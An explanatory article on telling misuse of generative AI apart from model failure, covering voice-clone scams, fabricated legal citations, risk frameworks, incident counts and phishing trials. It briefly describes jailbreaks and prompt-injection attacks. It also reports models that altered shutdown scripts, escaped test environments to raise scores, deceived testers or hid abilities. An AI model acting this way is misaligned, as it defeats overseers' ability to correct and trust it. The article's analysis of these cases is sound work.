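# Misuse of generative AI and failures of the models themselves: how they differ and which laws address each

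## What separates misuse from a model failure

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. It can harm people in two main ways. In misuse, a person uses an AI system while intending harm, or while knowingly breaking the law or violating another person's rights. In a model failure, which some official reports call a "malfunction", an error or unintended behaviour of the model causes harm that nobody intended. The remedies and most of the law differ between the two, although a fair number of cases involve both.

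A phone call in California is a plain case of misuse. In May 2026, a man told Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and he played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. Her daughter had been at work the whole time. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, attributes the call to voice cloning, in which software copies a person's voice from a recording and then speaks any words in it. On that account, the software did not malfunction.

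In a British tax dispute a year earlier, the software did go wrong and the user meant no harm. HMRC, the UK tax authority, wanted to recover pandemic grants for the self-employed that a web developer named Gunnarsson had claimed. On 20 May 2025, the day before the hearing, Gunnarsson, who had no lawyer, sent the Upper Tribunal a written argument citing three earlier decisions in his favour. HMRC searched public databases and its own and found that the decisions did not exist. Gunnarsson removed the passages the same day and accepted at the hearing that he had used online AI software to help write the argument. In *HMRC v Gunnarsson final decision*, judges Jones and Tilakapala (2025) found for HMRC but did not consider him "highly culpable", because he had no legal training, was short of time, and may not have understood that the material was fictitious.

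### The model, the application and the parties

Every such system is built around a generative model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large number of examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, describes how the learning works. Engineers pass the examples through layers of small connected units instead of writing rules for the task. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and when the model makes a mistake, a training algorithm adjusts the weights a little. After enough adjustments, the weights hold patterns such as word associations, shapes and sound structures, and the model can produce new material in the same style. For instance, a model trained on enough 19th-century Romantic poetry can write more of it.

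Both opening cases rest on this ability to continue a pattern. A voice model that has learned how the daughter sounds can produce sentences she never spoke. A text model that has seen many legal citations can produce "Patel v HMRC [2023] UKFTT 138 (TC)", one of Gunnarsson's three, which has the parties, year and tribunal code in the right places but refers to no real case. False output that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. A good likeness was all the caller in California needed, but it was no use to Gunnarsson without a real decision.

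Most people use a generative model through an application, meaning a product or service built around it, such as a chatbot, an image editor or a bank's assistant. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) treats the model, the prompt and the context of use as separate sources of risk, a distinction that helps show what an application adds. The application supplies standing instructions, often called a system prompt, which might give the model a role or rule out certain topics. It sends these to the model along with the user's text and often the earlier conversation. It may also filter requests and answers, connect the model to tools such as a search engine or a payment system, and require an account so that the company can identify users to block. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use or output, whether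 in the model's training, a filter or an account check.

Much of the protection against misuse of voice cloning depends on the application, since a company can add a consent check without changing the underlying voice model. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, published a test of six voice-cloning products in March 2025. Four of them, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, let the researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio once they had ticked a box saying they had the right to do so, as Arshad recounts. Descript and Resemble AI, which made the other two, had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder.

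Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Users can bypass an application's filters and account checks by running the model directly. Bengio and colleagues add that safeguards inside such models are easier to remove, and that a developer cannot recall a model after release.

Four parties recur below. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The deployer offers or uses the model in an application. The developer and deployer are often the same company, but many deployers license a model from somebody else. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that these deployers often get few details of how the developer built the model and tested it for risk. The user is the person who gives the system its task. A third-party victim has neither used the system nor agreed to its terms. Del Mastro and her daughter, whose voice was used, were both third-party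 victims. In the tax case, the model misled its own user, but HMRC, a third party, had to do the checking.

### Three questions for sorting a case

Three questions sort most cases:

1. Did someone intend the harm?
2. Did the model do what its developer said it should?
3. Which change would have prevented the harm?

The "someone" whose intent matters need not be the user. An outsider can hide instructions in a document that an innocent person's assistant will later read. Misuse also does not require malice. A person who sells songs in a singer's cloned voice, knowing that the singer refused permission, is misusing AI even if they wish the singer no harm. Carelessness does not count as misuse under this definition, which is narrower than some legal usage. *HMRC v Gunnarsson final decision*, for example, refers to sanctions for "the misuse of AI" by parties and their representatives in a passage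 about fictitious material that nobody had checked.

Evidence of intent tends to come from what people did outside the software. In November 2026, prosecutors in New York announced the indictment of three people accused of stealing about $129 million by posing as company executives and lawyers, using AI to mimic the executives' voices and sometimes their faces. Prosecutors say one defendant worked from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call" (ABC News, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys*, 2026). If a court accepts that, the script will be stronger evidence of intent than any log of what the voice software produced.

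Deciding whether a model failed requires a standard, because otherwise "failure" would cover any output that somebody disliked. The developer's documentation, advertising and usage rules supply one by describing what the model should do. The purpose of the application also matters. Piorkowski and colleagues observe that hallucination may be very important when a model summarises search results and perhaps irrelevant when it helps a novelist brainstorm. Similarly, a false summary of a contract could do much more damage than a false summary of a film review.

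The developer writes this standard, so a company could warn users that any output might be wrong and then count no error as a failure. A general warning should therefore not decide whether an error counts as a model failure. It affects how careful the user should have been, but an invented court decision is an error with or without the warning. The model has not failed, however, when the product does what it offers to do and clearly labels what the output is. If a lawyer asks a drafting tool for a sample witness statement, the tool labels the names and events as made up, and the lawyer files the statement as real without meaning to deceive anyone, the cause is the lawyer's carelessness.

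Crossing intent with the model's performance gives four combinations.

| | The model did what its developer said it should | The model did not do what its developer said it should |
|---|---|---|
| Someone intended harm or knowingly broke the law | Misuse without failure: a caller uses a cloned voice to get a mother to wire money | Both: a user words a request so that a chatbot writes malware its safeguards should have blocked |
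| Nobody intended harm or knowingly broke the law | Neither: a careless lawyer files a sample statement that the tool had labelled as invented | Failure without misuse: a chatbot makes up tribunal decisions for a man arguing his own case |

The malware request is a jailbreak, an input that someone writes to get past a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that these attacks have become harder, but users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The harm requires both the user's intent and the model's weakness.

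The table classifies cases by how the harm came about, not by who deserves the blame. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* reports that a defence lawyer appealed a client's murder conviction to New Mexico's highest court with a brief containing police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had made up. The lawyer had not vetted the text, and the court imposed a fine, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. This case belongs in the same cell as Gunnarsson's, since in both the model invented things and nothing suggests that the user knew. Yet the New Mexico court fined a professional, while the court in Gunnarsson's case was lenient with a man who had no training.

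Cases like Gunnarsson's may become common because so many people now use AI to write court papers. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford University researchers found signs of AI use in over a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection, that people brought in California's San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026. The figure suggests how many people are exposed to AI errors, though it doesn't measure how often those errors occur. *HMRC v Gunnarsson final decision* quotes British guidance for judges, which warns that litigants without lawyers rarely have the skills to verify what a chatbot tells them and may not know that it is prone to error.

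The third question, which change would have prevented the harm, is often the most useful because people can answer it before they agree on fault. A more accurate voice model would not have prevented the harm in the kidnapping call. A consent check might have, if the callers used a product that lacked one, and so might a code word. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, recommends in Arshad's article that relatives agree on a code word that only they know. In the tax case, a model that gave no citation when it had no real one would have helped, as would an application that looked up every citation in a case database before showing it. Gunnarsson could also have looked up the citations himself, as HMRC eventually did.

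Usually any one of several changes would have prevented the harm, and different people could have made them. Those people can include a company whose product worked perfectly. For example, a voice-cloning service whose only safeguard is a box for users to tick may have too few safeguards, even though none is broken. Testing the model can't settle whether the service should have had more, because that depends on whether the deployer took enough care.

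### Why the difference matters

Better models fail less often, but they do not reduce misuse in the same way and may make it more effective. Bengio and colleagues give the example of systems that write working code, which also help people to create malware. A capability that serves both legitimate and harmful ends is called dual use. Voice cloning is an obvious example. Arshad cites a finding by the security company McAfee that three seconds of speech were enough to produce a clone with an 85% match to the original speaker. A closer match would help a customer who records audiobooks, but also the man who rang Del Mastro. A developer therefore cannot show that misuse has fallen by announcing a lower error rate, or that its model is accurate for other users by blocking more criminals.

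The same distinction applies to deployers. Piorkowski and colleagues treat hallucination as a risk that stays with a model from one use to the next, though its importance varies with the use. The risk from hostile users depends much more on who can access the system. Prompt attacks matter less when a company limits a model to its own staff and controls how they use it than when it opens the same model to the public. Restricting access reduces the company's exposure to misuse but doesn't change the model, which will still sometimes invent citations for employees who use it honestly.

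The law divides along similar lines. The charges that ABC News lists in the $129 million case are wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering, all offences that predate voice cloning, and the prosecution will depend on what the defendants did and intended. After a model failure there is no intention to prove, so a court asks whether a product was defective, or whether the developer, the deployer or the user took proper care. The judges in *HMRC v Gunnarsson final decision* considered only the user's part of that question. They held that people without lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they submit, and then asked how much they could fairly expect of this litigant. If someone in Del Mastro's position sued the maker of a cloning tool over a defect, the maker would reply that the tool had copied the voice very well, so a better argument would be that the maker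 should have checked whose voice it was.

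## How risk frameworks and incident records sort the two

Standards bodies, universities and AI companies have published many schemes for classifying the risks of AI, and researchers use some of them to count incidents. Most schemes have a category close to misuse and another close to model failure, but their rules for assigning events to those categories differ. The same event may count as misuse under one scheme and as a technical defect under another. Any figure for how much AI harm comes from misuse therefore depends on which scheme's rules the researchers followed.

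### Four ways to sort a risk

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, sorts risks mainly by where the harm comes from, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable output, such as invented facts and faulty code, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Systemic risks result from the widespread use of AI across the economy and society, and the two examples are disruption to jobs and a weakening of people's independent judgement. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and so leaves out bias, privacy and copyright,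 which the 2025 edition covered. It therefore has no section on faults such as a chatbot giving worse answers to one ethnic group, which is a malfunction by most standards.

China's main scheme comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's most influential AI standards body. The first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), had two classes, as the law firm summary DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) sets out: risks inherent in the technology and risks from its application. The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), dates from September 2026 and has three classes, each of which rests on a different view of what AI is:

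- As information technology, AI has unavoidable weaknesses in its models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. These are inherent risks.
- As a tool, AI is open to misuse of several kinds. These are application risks.
- As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, AI affects social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and might even escape human control. These are secondary risks, which some translations call "derivative".

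The Chinese text uses three words for what can go wrong when people apply the tool, meaning wrong use, excessive use and malicious use. A careless user and a fraudster therefore fall into the same class. Although intent matters a great deal in court, TC260 does not classify risks by it.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), produced by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications. It records separately whether a human or an AI system caused each risk, whether the cause acted intentionally, and whether the risk arose before or after the system went into use. Humans caused 39% of the risks and AI systems 41%, while 34% were intentional and 35% unintentional. The rest were unclear or fell under some other cause. Most risks (62%) arose after the system went into use, and 13% arose before. These percentages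 are shares of the risks that experts have written about and don't measure how often each harm occurs. The repository also sorts the same risks by subject into seven domains, including "Malicious actors & misuse" (16%) and "AI system safety, failures, & limitations" (26%).

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, presents the narrowest of the four schemes, which covers only misuse. It defines misuse as deliberate use of generative AI that may cause harm, together with attacks on the AI systems themselves, and excludes hallucination and bias where no identifiable person is behind the harm. The scheme separates tactics that exploit what a system can do, such as cloning a voice to impersonate somebody, from tactics that compromise the system, such as jailbreaks.

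This definition of misuse is wider than one based on wrongful intent. It covers political campaigns that used AI to flatter a candidate without telling voters, which often does not break the tool's rules. It also covers a program that lets artists invisibly alter their pictures so that a model trained on them without permission will work badly. Marchal and colleagues count that program as one of only two real-world compromises of AI systems in their data, although artists use it to protect their own work.

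### Where the schemes disagree

Five examples show how far the schemes agree. For the MIT repository, the table gives the subject domain.

| | Bengio and colleagues | TC260, version 3.0 | Slattery and colleagues | Marchal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caller clones a voice to get money | Malicious use | Application risk | Malicious actors and misuse | Misuse: exploits a capability |
| A chatbot invents a court decision | Malfunction | Inherent risk | Misinformation | Not covered |
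| An attacker injects instructions into a model's input | No heading of its own | Inherent risk | Privacy and security | Misuse: compromises the system |
| An agent attacks a network that nobody told it to attack | Malfunction | Application risk, with similar behaviour also under inherent risk | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Not covered |
| Widespread use of AI costs people their jobs | Systemic risk | Secondary risk | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Not covered |

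The schemes agree about the voice clone, and none of those that cover invented court decisions classifies them as misuse. They disagree about injection attacks, in which someone plants malicious instructions in what a model reads. TC260 lists these attacks beside hallucination, as a weakness of the model, because the attacker exploits the model's technical characteristics and flaws. Marchal and colleagues list them as misuse because the attacker acts deliberately. Both descriptions are accurate, since the attack, like a jailbreak, needs both a hostile person and a weakness in the model.

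Whether injection attacks are filed under inherent risk or misuse affects who has to respond. TC260 pairs each class of risk with its own technical countermeasures, so filing them under inherent risk puts the burden on whoever builds and secures the model, while filing them under misuse draws attention to the attacker, whom the company may never identify. Slattery and colleagues avoid the choice by putting attacks on AI systems under "Privacy & security", separate from both misuse and system failure. But an injection attack would get the same answers to their three causal questions as a voice-cloning fraud, because in both cases a human acted on purpose after the system went into use.

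Agents that break rules on their own are even harder to classify. TC260's inherent risks include models that take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive their testers or refuse instructions. It mentions reports of models that altered a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. Its application risks include agents that pursue a legitimate task, form an intention to attack along the way and carry out the attack themselves. A model that breaks into an outside system to raise its test score fits both descriptions. TC260 lists the escape of AI from human control, which might begin with such behaviour, under a third category, secondary risks.

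TC260 probably sorts some risks by the part of the technology that fails and others by what is harmed. The autonomous attack appears in a passage about damage to network security, next to criminals who use AI for hacking. The framework classes hallucination as an inherent risk, but an injury caused by a factory robot's hallucinated decision as an application risk. Foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips also count as an inherent risk, though they are neither a defect of a model nor a misuse of one. "Inherent risk" in this framework therefore covers much more than model failure.

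Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so the MIT scheme allows for an AI system that causes harm intentionally. A model that hides its abilities from testers would qualify. The 34% of risks that they class as intentional is therefore not an estimate of misuse, which requires a person with a wrongful purpose.

Some schemes sort harms by consequence and hardly separate misuse from model failure. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a group led from Chinese and British research institutions, uses five areas of impact. One, "critical system risks", covers errors, operational failures and malicious attacks. This grouping suits a hospital or power company, which has to keep running whether a bug or a hacker has stopped its software. It is less useful for deciding whether to repair the model or look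 for a culprit.

### Causes that a two-way split leaves out

Three of the four schemes in the table include harm that involves neither a wrongdoer nor a faulty system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, made an early argument for including it. At the time, analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, where an accident meant harm from a system behaving in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, which is either the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. Policymakers then think of punishing the person or improving the engineering. The chain of causes is often longer, and it may be better to intervene earlier in it.

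Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, this helped cause and widen the war. The trains ran as planned, and nobody had misused them. For AI, the comparable worry is a system that could find another country's hidden nuclear missiles by analysing surveillance data. A government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wants no war and no AI system takes part in the fighting.

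The same argument applies to events that look like ordinary accidents. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the engineers feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and that they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. A better vision system would not have saved the victim, but a rule against testing on public roads with the brake disabled might have.

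The third category in today's frameworks answers only part of this objection. It covers AI's effects on society, such as lost jobs and weakened judgement, whereas in the Uber case commercial pressure contributed to an unsafe product. A scheme based on immediate causes would probably still class the crash as a malfunction. Slattery and colleagues come closer than the others, with separate headings for competition between developers and for failures of governance, though these hold 1% and 4% of the risks in their collection.

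A structural cause does not clear the individuals involved, since somebody disabled that brake and somebody could have refused. Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose the structural perspective as an addition to misuse and accident, not a replacement for them. Negligence is harder to place. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the online forum LessWrong about risks to human survival, puts negligent harm between accident and misuse. Another, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah's point seems right for products already on sale, where a lack of intent does not rule out blame.

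### What the incident databases hold

Frameworks list what could go wrong, so researchers who want to know what has gone wrong rely mainly on three public collections. People submit entries to the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, and reviewers check the entries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the third, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news reports automatically and groups them. It includes hazards, which are events that could lead to harm but have not yet.

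The OECD's monitor took in about 2,700 records in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026, according to the World Internet Conference. At that pace, the 2026 total would be nearly 7,000. The Conference warns against reading this increase as growth in actual incidents, because press coverage and changes in how the OECD collects reports both affect the total. It also describes misuse and crime as particularly prominent in the records, but gives no figure separating them from failures.

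Screening greatly reduces these totals. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked each OECD record for harm that had actually occurred, combined reports of the same event, and merged duplicates into the entries from the two other databases. This left 6,129 incidents from the OECD's monitor between January 2016 and early September 2026, while the unscreened totals since the start of 2024 alone come to almost 12,000.

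### How much of the recorded harm is misuse

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed count for generative AI in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They took 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and two researchers coded each by hand for who was harmed, what the harm was and what contributed to it. They call the contributing factors "failure modes", a term that covers human conduct as well as technical faults. One incident could receive several codes.

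| Stage at which the problem arose | Total | Codes within it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use 198; undisclosed or unwelcome use 80; improper use 23; contested use 7 |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination 56; output that does not meet users' expectations 36; weakness against hostile prompts 19; failed safeguards 13; lack of common sense 2 |
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection 86; poor training data 25; resource demands 3 |
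| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use 6; unclear information about the model's abilities 3 |

The counts for individual codes add up to slightly more than some of the stage totals, presumably because an incident with two codes from the same stage counts only once in that stage's total.

Counting all 301 cases as misuse could overstate misuse by half. The 198 cases of malicious use, about 40% of all the incidents, are clearly misuse. The 80 cases of undisclosed or unwelcome use are a mixture, ranging from students who knowingly cheated to the replacement of human artists with AI images, which angered people but may have broken no law. Improper use is carelessness, in which someone relied on AI for work that requires a professional licence or has industry standards and did not check the output properly.

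Court cases with invented citations show why several codes per incident are necessary. Li and colleagues coded these cases as both "hallucination" and "improper use" because the harm required a system that invented citations and a user who did not check them. A researcher who allowed only one code would have had to choose between the two, and that choice would have determined whether all such cases counted as technical failures.

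Most of the harm fell on people and organisations that had not used the system. Harms to autonomy, which include impersonation and were the most common kind, affected someone other than the user in all but one case. Users were most often harmed by hallucination. Li and colleagues argue that this weakens an ordinary check on risky technology, which is that the people who choose its benefits also bear its dangers. It also limits what testing a model can achieve, because accuracy tests mainly protect the model's users, and the safety of someone depicted in a deepfake depends on how other people use the model.

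### Why other counts give a different picture

Velázquez and colleagues analysed 639 incidents and found nearly the opposite. According to Li and colleagues, that study found that most of the harms were not malicious and that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person dealing directly with the system. However, the 639 incidents covered AI of all kinds. Li and colleagues think that generative AI causes harm differently, and their own data give this some support. Malicious use was the most common problem with systems that produce images, video or audio, which are useful to fraudsters because they can copy a face or voice. Hallucination was prominent among the 219 incidents with systems that produce text. But the type of AI may not explain the whole difference between the two studies, because their methods also differed. Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their incidents.

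*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts 133 entries from the AI Incident Database into nine categories, but it contradicts itself about which were most common. The methods section lists unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures, while the results section reports 81 cases of misuse (61%), 36 of unreliable outputs (27%) and 7 involving the supply chain. The sections also give different periods, 2019 to 2025 in one and late May to mid-November 2025 in the other. The itemised results deserve more weight. They put misuse well ahead and leave at most nine cases for bias and five other categories combined, so bias cannot have been near the top.

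Even so, the 61% is not comparable with the 40% for malicious use. Huwyler defines misuse to include unintended and unethical uses as well as malicious ones, and lists under it prompt injection, jailbreaks and employees' use of unapproved AI tools. This definition is closer to the whole "use" category of Li and colleagues, which covers 60% of their incidents. The two figures may be close partly by chance, since the periods and sources differ, but the match suggests that much of the apparent disagreement comes from how broadly each study defines its categories.

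Attacks on models are hard to classify in incident records, as they are in risk frameworks. The 2025 count treated weakness against hostile prompts as a development problem. For a later survey of 960 Americans, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) dropped that code because it overlapped with malicious use and failed safeguards. The researchers wrote 24 short scenarios, each meant to illustrate one failure mode, and asked eight experts to check them. Two scenarios had to be moved to another category, and four had more than one plausible answer. Since a quarter of the examples written for the purpose were hard to classify, a press report that leaves out many of the facts will often be harder.

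The choice of which incidents to include can reverse a result even when the coding rules stay the same. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues assembled from the three databases, 43% fell under the MIT domain of malicious actors and misuse, and 13% under AI system safety, failures and limitations. The team then kept only the 1,901 incidents it could match to companies with suitable filings at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Misuse dropped to 8% and system safety rose to 30%, mainly because misuse reports often don't include a company's name. In 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, nobody had identified an organisation that provided or deployed the system, and a private person who makes a deepfake at home does not count as a deployer. Product failures are easier to trace to a company because reports of them usually include a brand name.

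The 13% leaves out many hallucinations because the MIT scheme puts false information in a separate domain from system safety. Allmendinger and colleagues also used a broader group of "system failures", which makes up 42% of the matched incidents. It combines false information, lack of robustness and security vulnerabilities, so it includes attacks on AI systems. Comparing two such studies requires knowing how each classifies attacks on models and careless use, since these are the cases most often counted as misuse in one study and as model failure in another.

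### What the press leaves out

All three databases depend heavily on what journalists report. Li and colleagues expect them to contain too many sensational, easily understood events, such as deepfake impersonations, and too few faults in data collection or safeguards, which companies have little reason to publicise. The companies' own reports do not fill the gap, since the company involved had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings. Large, English-speaking companies are also over-represented. Huwyler suspects that the low count for bias has a similar cause, since organisations often keep such failures to themselves.

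Some misuse also goes unnoticed. Students and employees who use AI against the rules try to hide it, and Marchal and colleagues warn that covert operations and new techniques may escape detection. Nearly nine in ten of the 191 cases they collected, from January 2023 to March 2024, exploited ordinary capabilities, and almost all the attacks on AI systems were demonstrations by researchers. Those figures predate the wide use of agents that read web pages and email on someone's behalf, so they are a poor guide to how often AI systems are attacked now.

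Both databases that Li and colleagues used also define an incident as a single event, so they would capture little of any gradual harm, such as a loss of skill among people who rely on AI. Where a report did not make clear whether anyone had been hurt, the coders assumed the worst case. For example, one entry described a chatbot that persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as though the advice had been wrong.

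None of these collections records how many times people used AI without trouble, so nobody can turn the counts into a rate. Li and colleagues found 198 cases of malicious use and 56 of hallucination, but this does not mean malicious use is three or four times as common. A user who spots an invented reference usually deletes it and tells no one, while a fake video of a politician makes the news. Gunnarsson's three non-existent decisions are on record only because HMRC looked them up and the tribunal published its judgment.

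## Fraud and impersonation

Fraud is easier to study than most misuse of AI, because victims report it to the police, researchers can send harmless test emails, and people who escape from scam operations can describe the work. Even so, Bengio and colleagues find that there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe AI-assisted crime is.

### The steps of a scam

In a typical scam, criminals find targets, build a false identity, talk to the victim, obtain a payment, and move the money out of reach. Generative AI helps much more with the first three steps than with the last two. The pattern is clearest in romance-baiting, in which a scammer courts or befriends a stranger online for weeks and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five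 victims of this fraud between 2022 and 2025. Most of the insiders were low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into scam compounds in Southeast Asia.

The search for targets starts with bulk messages, often disguised as a text to a wrong number. Workers ask whoever replies about their job, family and investments, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. Translation software lets them do this in languages they don't speak. A model can also research people one at a time. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searched the web for each person in a trial, and it produced an accurate and useful profile in 88% of cases. Because a model can also word every message differently, filters that look for known scam text catch fewer of them, as Heiding and Lermen (2025) argue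 in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*

Workers create the false identity by registering social media accounts with purchased IDs and taking on a persona. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, which managers chose because most men would not ask about the details. When a victim wants to see the person, workers make a short video call with software that swaps their face for the persona's. The researchers asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onward, and at least three-quarters reported faked faces or voices. The fake investment site needs no AI; one trafficking victim said a ready-made copy, with its source code, cost a little over $200.

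Text models contribute most to the conversation with the victim. All 34 insiders said that workers used ChatGPT every day. The workers had it polish rough drafts, translate into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French, and draft replies to the victim's recent messages.

Once the victim trusts the persona, low-level workers hand over to senior staff, who show the victim false profits and often allow a small withdrawal. They then press for larger sums and invent fees when the victim tries to take the money out. Insiders described this stage as too important to leave to automation. The victim usually authorises the payments, which affects whether a bank has to refund them. The money then passes through long chains of transactions, where AI mainly helps criminals open accounts in other people's names.

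### Cloned voices and faces

A scammer who impersonates someone the victim knows can skip the weeks of building trust. A caller using a copy of her daughter's voice took $5,400 from Deborah Del Mastro in five hours. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, classes such calls as "distress" scams and notes that the callers now imitate other relatives and close friends as well as grandchildren. In 2025 the FBI also warned that criminals were posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages.

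The best-known case of a faked executive dates from early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received an email about a confidential transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues. Seeing a familiar face on a call had been a sensible way to check a strange email, but the fraudsters had anticipated this and used deepfakes to impersonate everyone else on the call. The employee made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million ($25 million).

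Listeners are bad at telling cloned voices from real ones. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that participants judged a real voice and its clone to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The voices belonged to strangers. A parent knows their child's voice far better, but may not listen critically if they think the child is in danger, and no ethical experiment could easily reproduce that fear.

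Forged faces can also deceive automated checks. Many banks and payment apps let new customers verify their identity by video, and use "liveness" checks, such as asking the person to blink or turn their head, to rule out a photograph. In June 2026 India's cybercrime centre warned that criminals were luring people into video calls through job portals, dating sites and social media and recording these movements. According to The New Indian Express' *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs* (2026), AI software then turns the recording into a replica that can open accounts or take over existing ones. The centre gave no count of cases. The person impersonated may lose nothing at first and learn of the fraud only when a bank or the police ask about an account they never opened.

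Some job applicants have used altered voices in online interviews. The FBI believes they generally want access to the employer's computer network, so the reported losses probably understate the harm.

### Why cheap contact matters

The following example is illustrative, with invented numbers. Let *p* be the share of targets who end up paying, *V* the average amount the fraudster takes from each of them, and *c* the cost of contacting one target. The expected profit per target is

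*pV* − *c*

Suppose that one target in 1,000 pays (*p* = 0.1%) and that each loses $500 (*V*). The fraudster then collects an average of $0.50 per target (*pV*). If contacting each target takes $1 worth of a worker's time, the fraudster loses $0.50 per target. If software cuts that cost to $0.01, the fraudster gains $0.49. Over 100,000 targets, a loss of $50,000 becomes a profit of $49,000, even though the messages are no more persuasive. The model makes no error here, so a more reliable model would not change the result.

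Cheap contact also makes it harder for public warnings to make fraud unprofitable. At one cent per contact, the success rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to one in 50,000 before the fraudster lost money.

Measured costs suggest the example is plausible. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to research each target and write a personal email by hand. Their automated tool did the same job for roughly four cents. Even at a wage of $1 an hour, 34 minutes would cost 57 cents, more than the fraudster in the example can expect to earn from a target. In the researchers' economic model, automation increases profitability by up to 50 times for large audiences, provided the attacker recovers the cost of building the tool.

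The formula leaves out the cost of talking to targets who reply. If one target in 100 replies and each conversation costs $60, that adds 60 cents per target, and the fraud loses money again however cheap the first message was. Cheap messages therefore help frauds that need only a click or a password much more than frauds that need weeks of chat, unless software can do the chatting too.

### What the phishing trials found

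Phishing is sending messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password, and spear phishing tailors them to a particular person. Researchers can test both by sending links to a harmless page and counting the clicks.

In their 2024 trial, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities, who expected targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. In one group, 12% clicked on an ordinary spam email adapted to get past filters. The click rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote alone, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. Each group had only about 25 people, so the 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 35% to 72%. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. The trial shows that automated emails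 can work very well, but not that they match the best a human could do. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same trial and shouldn't be counted as a second one.

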